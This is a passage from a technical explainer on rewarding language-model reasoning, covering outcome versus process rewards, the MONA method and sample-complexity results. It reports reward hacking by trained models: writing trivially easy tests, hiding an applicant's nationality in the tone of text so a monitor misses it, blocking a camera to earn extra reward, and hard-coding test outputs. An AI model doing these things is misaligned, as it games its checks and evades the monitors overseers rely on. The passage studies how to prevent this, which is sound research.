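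When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, the influence of its reasoning fell on 19 and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar accuracy. A process reward on such a task could change the reasoning text without changing how the model finds the answer.

Yu and colleagues then rewarded influence and sufficiency along with right answers. Both measures improved, and accuracy matched that of outcome training. This supports changing the incentives, since equally accurate policies can differ in how much their answers depend on the reasoning. But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, and reasoning can count as sufficient even if it leaves out necessary steps.

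### MONA: approval instead of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans in which an early step prepares a later one to earn an undeserved reward. The name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The reward for a step is

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training uses myopic credit, so later rewards don't affect the step. The overseer can still encourage useful preparation, but only if its value is apparent without seeing what happens next.

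In one of their three test environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The following figures are invented to show the difference in credit.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for tests, full return | Credit for tests, MONA |
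|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Too simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With full-return credit, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the measured reward was lower but the code did better on the separate tests. As the table shows, MONA removed the reason to prefer simple tests without adding one to prefer varied tests.

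In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues made nationality a perfect predictor of the decision that earned the reward. With full-return credit, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the text. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but it almost never flagged the text. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information. The monitor had little influence, since the model trained with full returns still hid the information in the text when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward.

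The third environment was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and be rewarded for both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while MONA agents pushed in only one box. When approval was less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but at some planning horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

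Approval must not depend on what the step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Other methods that use myopic credit may have the same problem. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues also depend on how well another policy finishes, so a step that sets up an undeserved success for that policy would earn a reward.

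MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

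The method does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs. Training also rewards bad steps that look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### Why improvement payments cannot favor sound steps

These methods are meant to change outcome incentives, but improvement rewards with full-return credit can't do that, even with a perfect judge. The flawed dice solution, for example, claims that a total of at least 10 requires a 6 on the first die. Suppose the potential is the judge's rating of the reasoning, which starts at 0.60 and falls to 0 after this claim.

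| Solution | Rewards before the last step | Reward for the last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful count | 0, +0.10, +0.25 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 0.40 |
| False claim | −0.60 | 1 − 0 = +1.00 | 0.40 |

The false claim loses 0.60, but the right answer that follows regains all of it. If steps are rewarded for improving a final estimate, the two solutions again receive equal totals because they end with the same estimate. A policy that reaches right answers by unsound steps therefore remains exactly as good as before, as does a harmful plan with a good outcome score.

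Changing this requires a reward or penalty that doesn't cancel. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and writes an unsound step in 20% of its solutions, while another is right 78% of the time and does so in 5%. If each solution with an unsound step loses λ, the sounder policy earns more when

0.78 − 0.05λ > 0.80 − 0.20λ,

which means λ above about 0.13. The developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for better reasoning.

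MONA avoids the cancellation by crediting each step with its own approval instead of the full return. If the approvals were exact changes in an overseer's estimate, they would cancel under full-return credit with a final potential of zero, but not under MONA.

### Choosing among equally good policies

Step rewards that preserve outcome incentives may still affect which of several equally good policies training finds. A model trained on a limited number of attempts doesn't try every policy, and less noisy updates could lead it to a different one. But with full-return credit, exact shaping leaves the average update unchanged, so it doesn't ensure that the model finds a sounder policy.

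Other changes have improved reasoning while keeping the outcome reward. Yu and colleagues found that imitating a small set of good solutions before outcome training made the reasoning more influential and more sufficient. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, changed how much each question counts. If only one of 32 attempts is right, GRPO gives it a multiplier of about 5.6, versus 1 for each right attempt when half are right. With five answer choices, random guessing would get about six of the 32 right, so a single success is probably luck. Schumann and Riezler gave such successes less weight, which improved answers and reasoning. Right answers to the same question still received equal credit, so the method did not reward sound steps directly.

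Jia and colleagues asked how much more data a developer needs when only the total reward for each solution is available. Their method learns a reward for every step by making the predicted step rewards add up to the observed totals. For a policy π, the resulting error in expected reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / N),

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of solutions in the data, |𝓡| is the number of reward models considered and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the policy that produced the data to reach some state and take some step there. With C fixed, twice as many steps require about eight times as many solutions. Under these assumptions, outcome supervision is therefore not much harder statistically than process supervision. Jia and colleagues conclude that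 any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

Errors in the step rewards could go unnoticed if they cancelled in the totals. The proof rules this out where many solutions pass through the same state, because different beginnings then combine with different endings, and the errors can't cancel in every combination. But when the state is the full text so far, only one sequence of steps leads to it, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then grows to the coverage factor for whole solutions. If π is twice as likely to take each of 20 steps, that factor is 2²⁰, or about a million.

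The result also assumes a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data, and gives an efficient method for outcome rewards under a similar coverage condition. It also constructs a two-step task that is much harder to learn from outcomes alone. With only an outcome reward, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, but with a reward for each step it grows only with the square of that number.

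Both analyses assume that the outcome reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so if the step rewards measure soundness, the outcome reward must measure it too. A label based only on whether the final answer is right gives the careful dice solution and the false claim the same total, so even unlimited data with such labels can't teach a model to prefer the careful solution.
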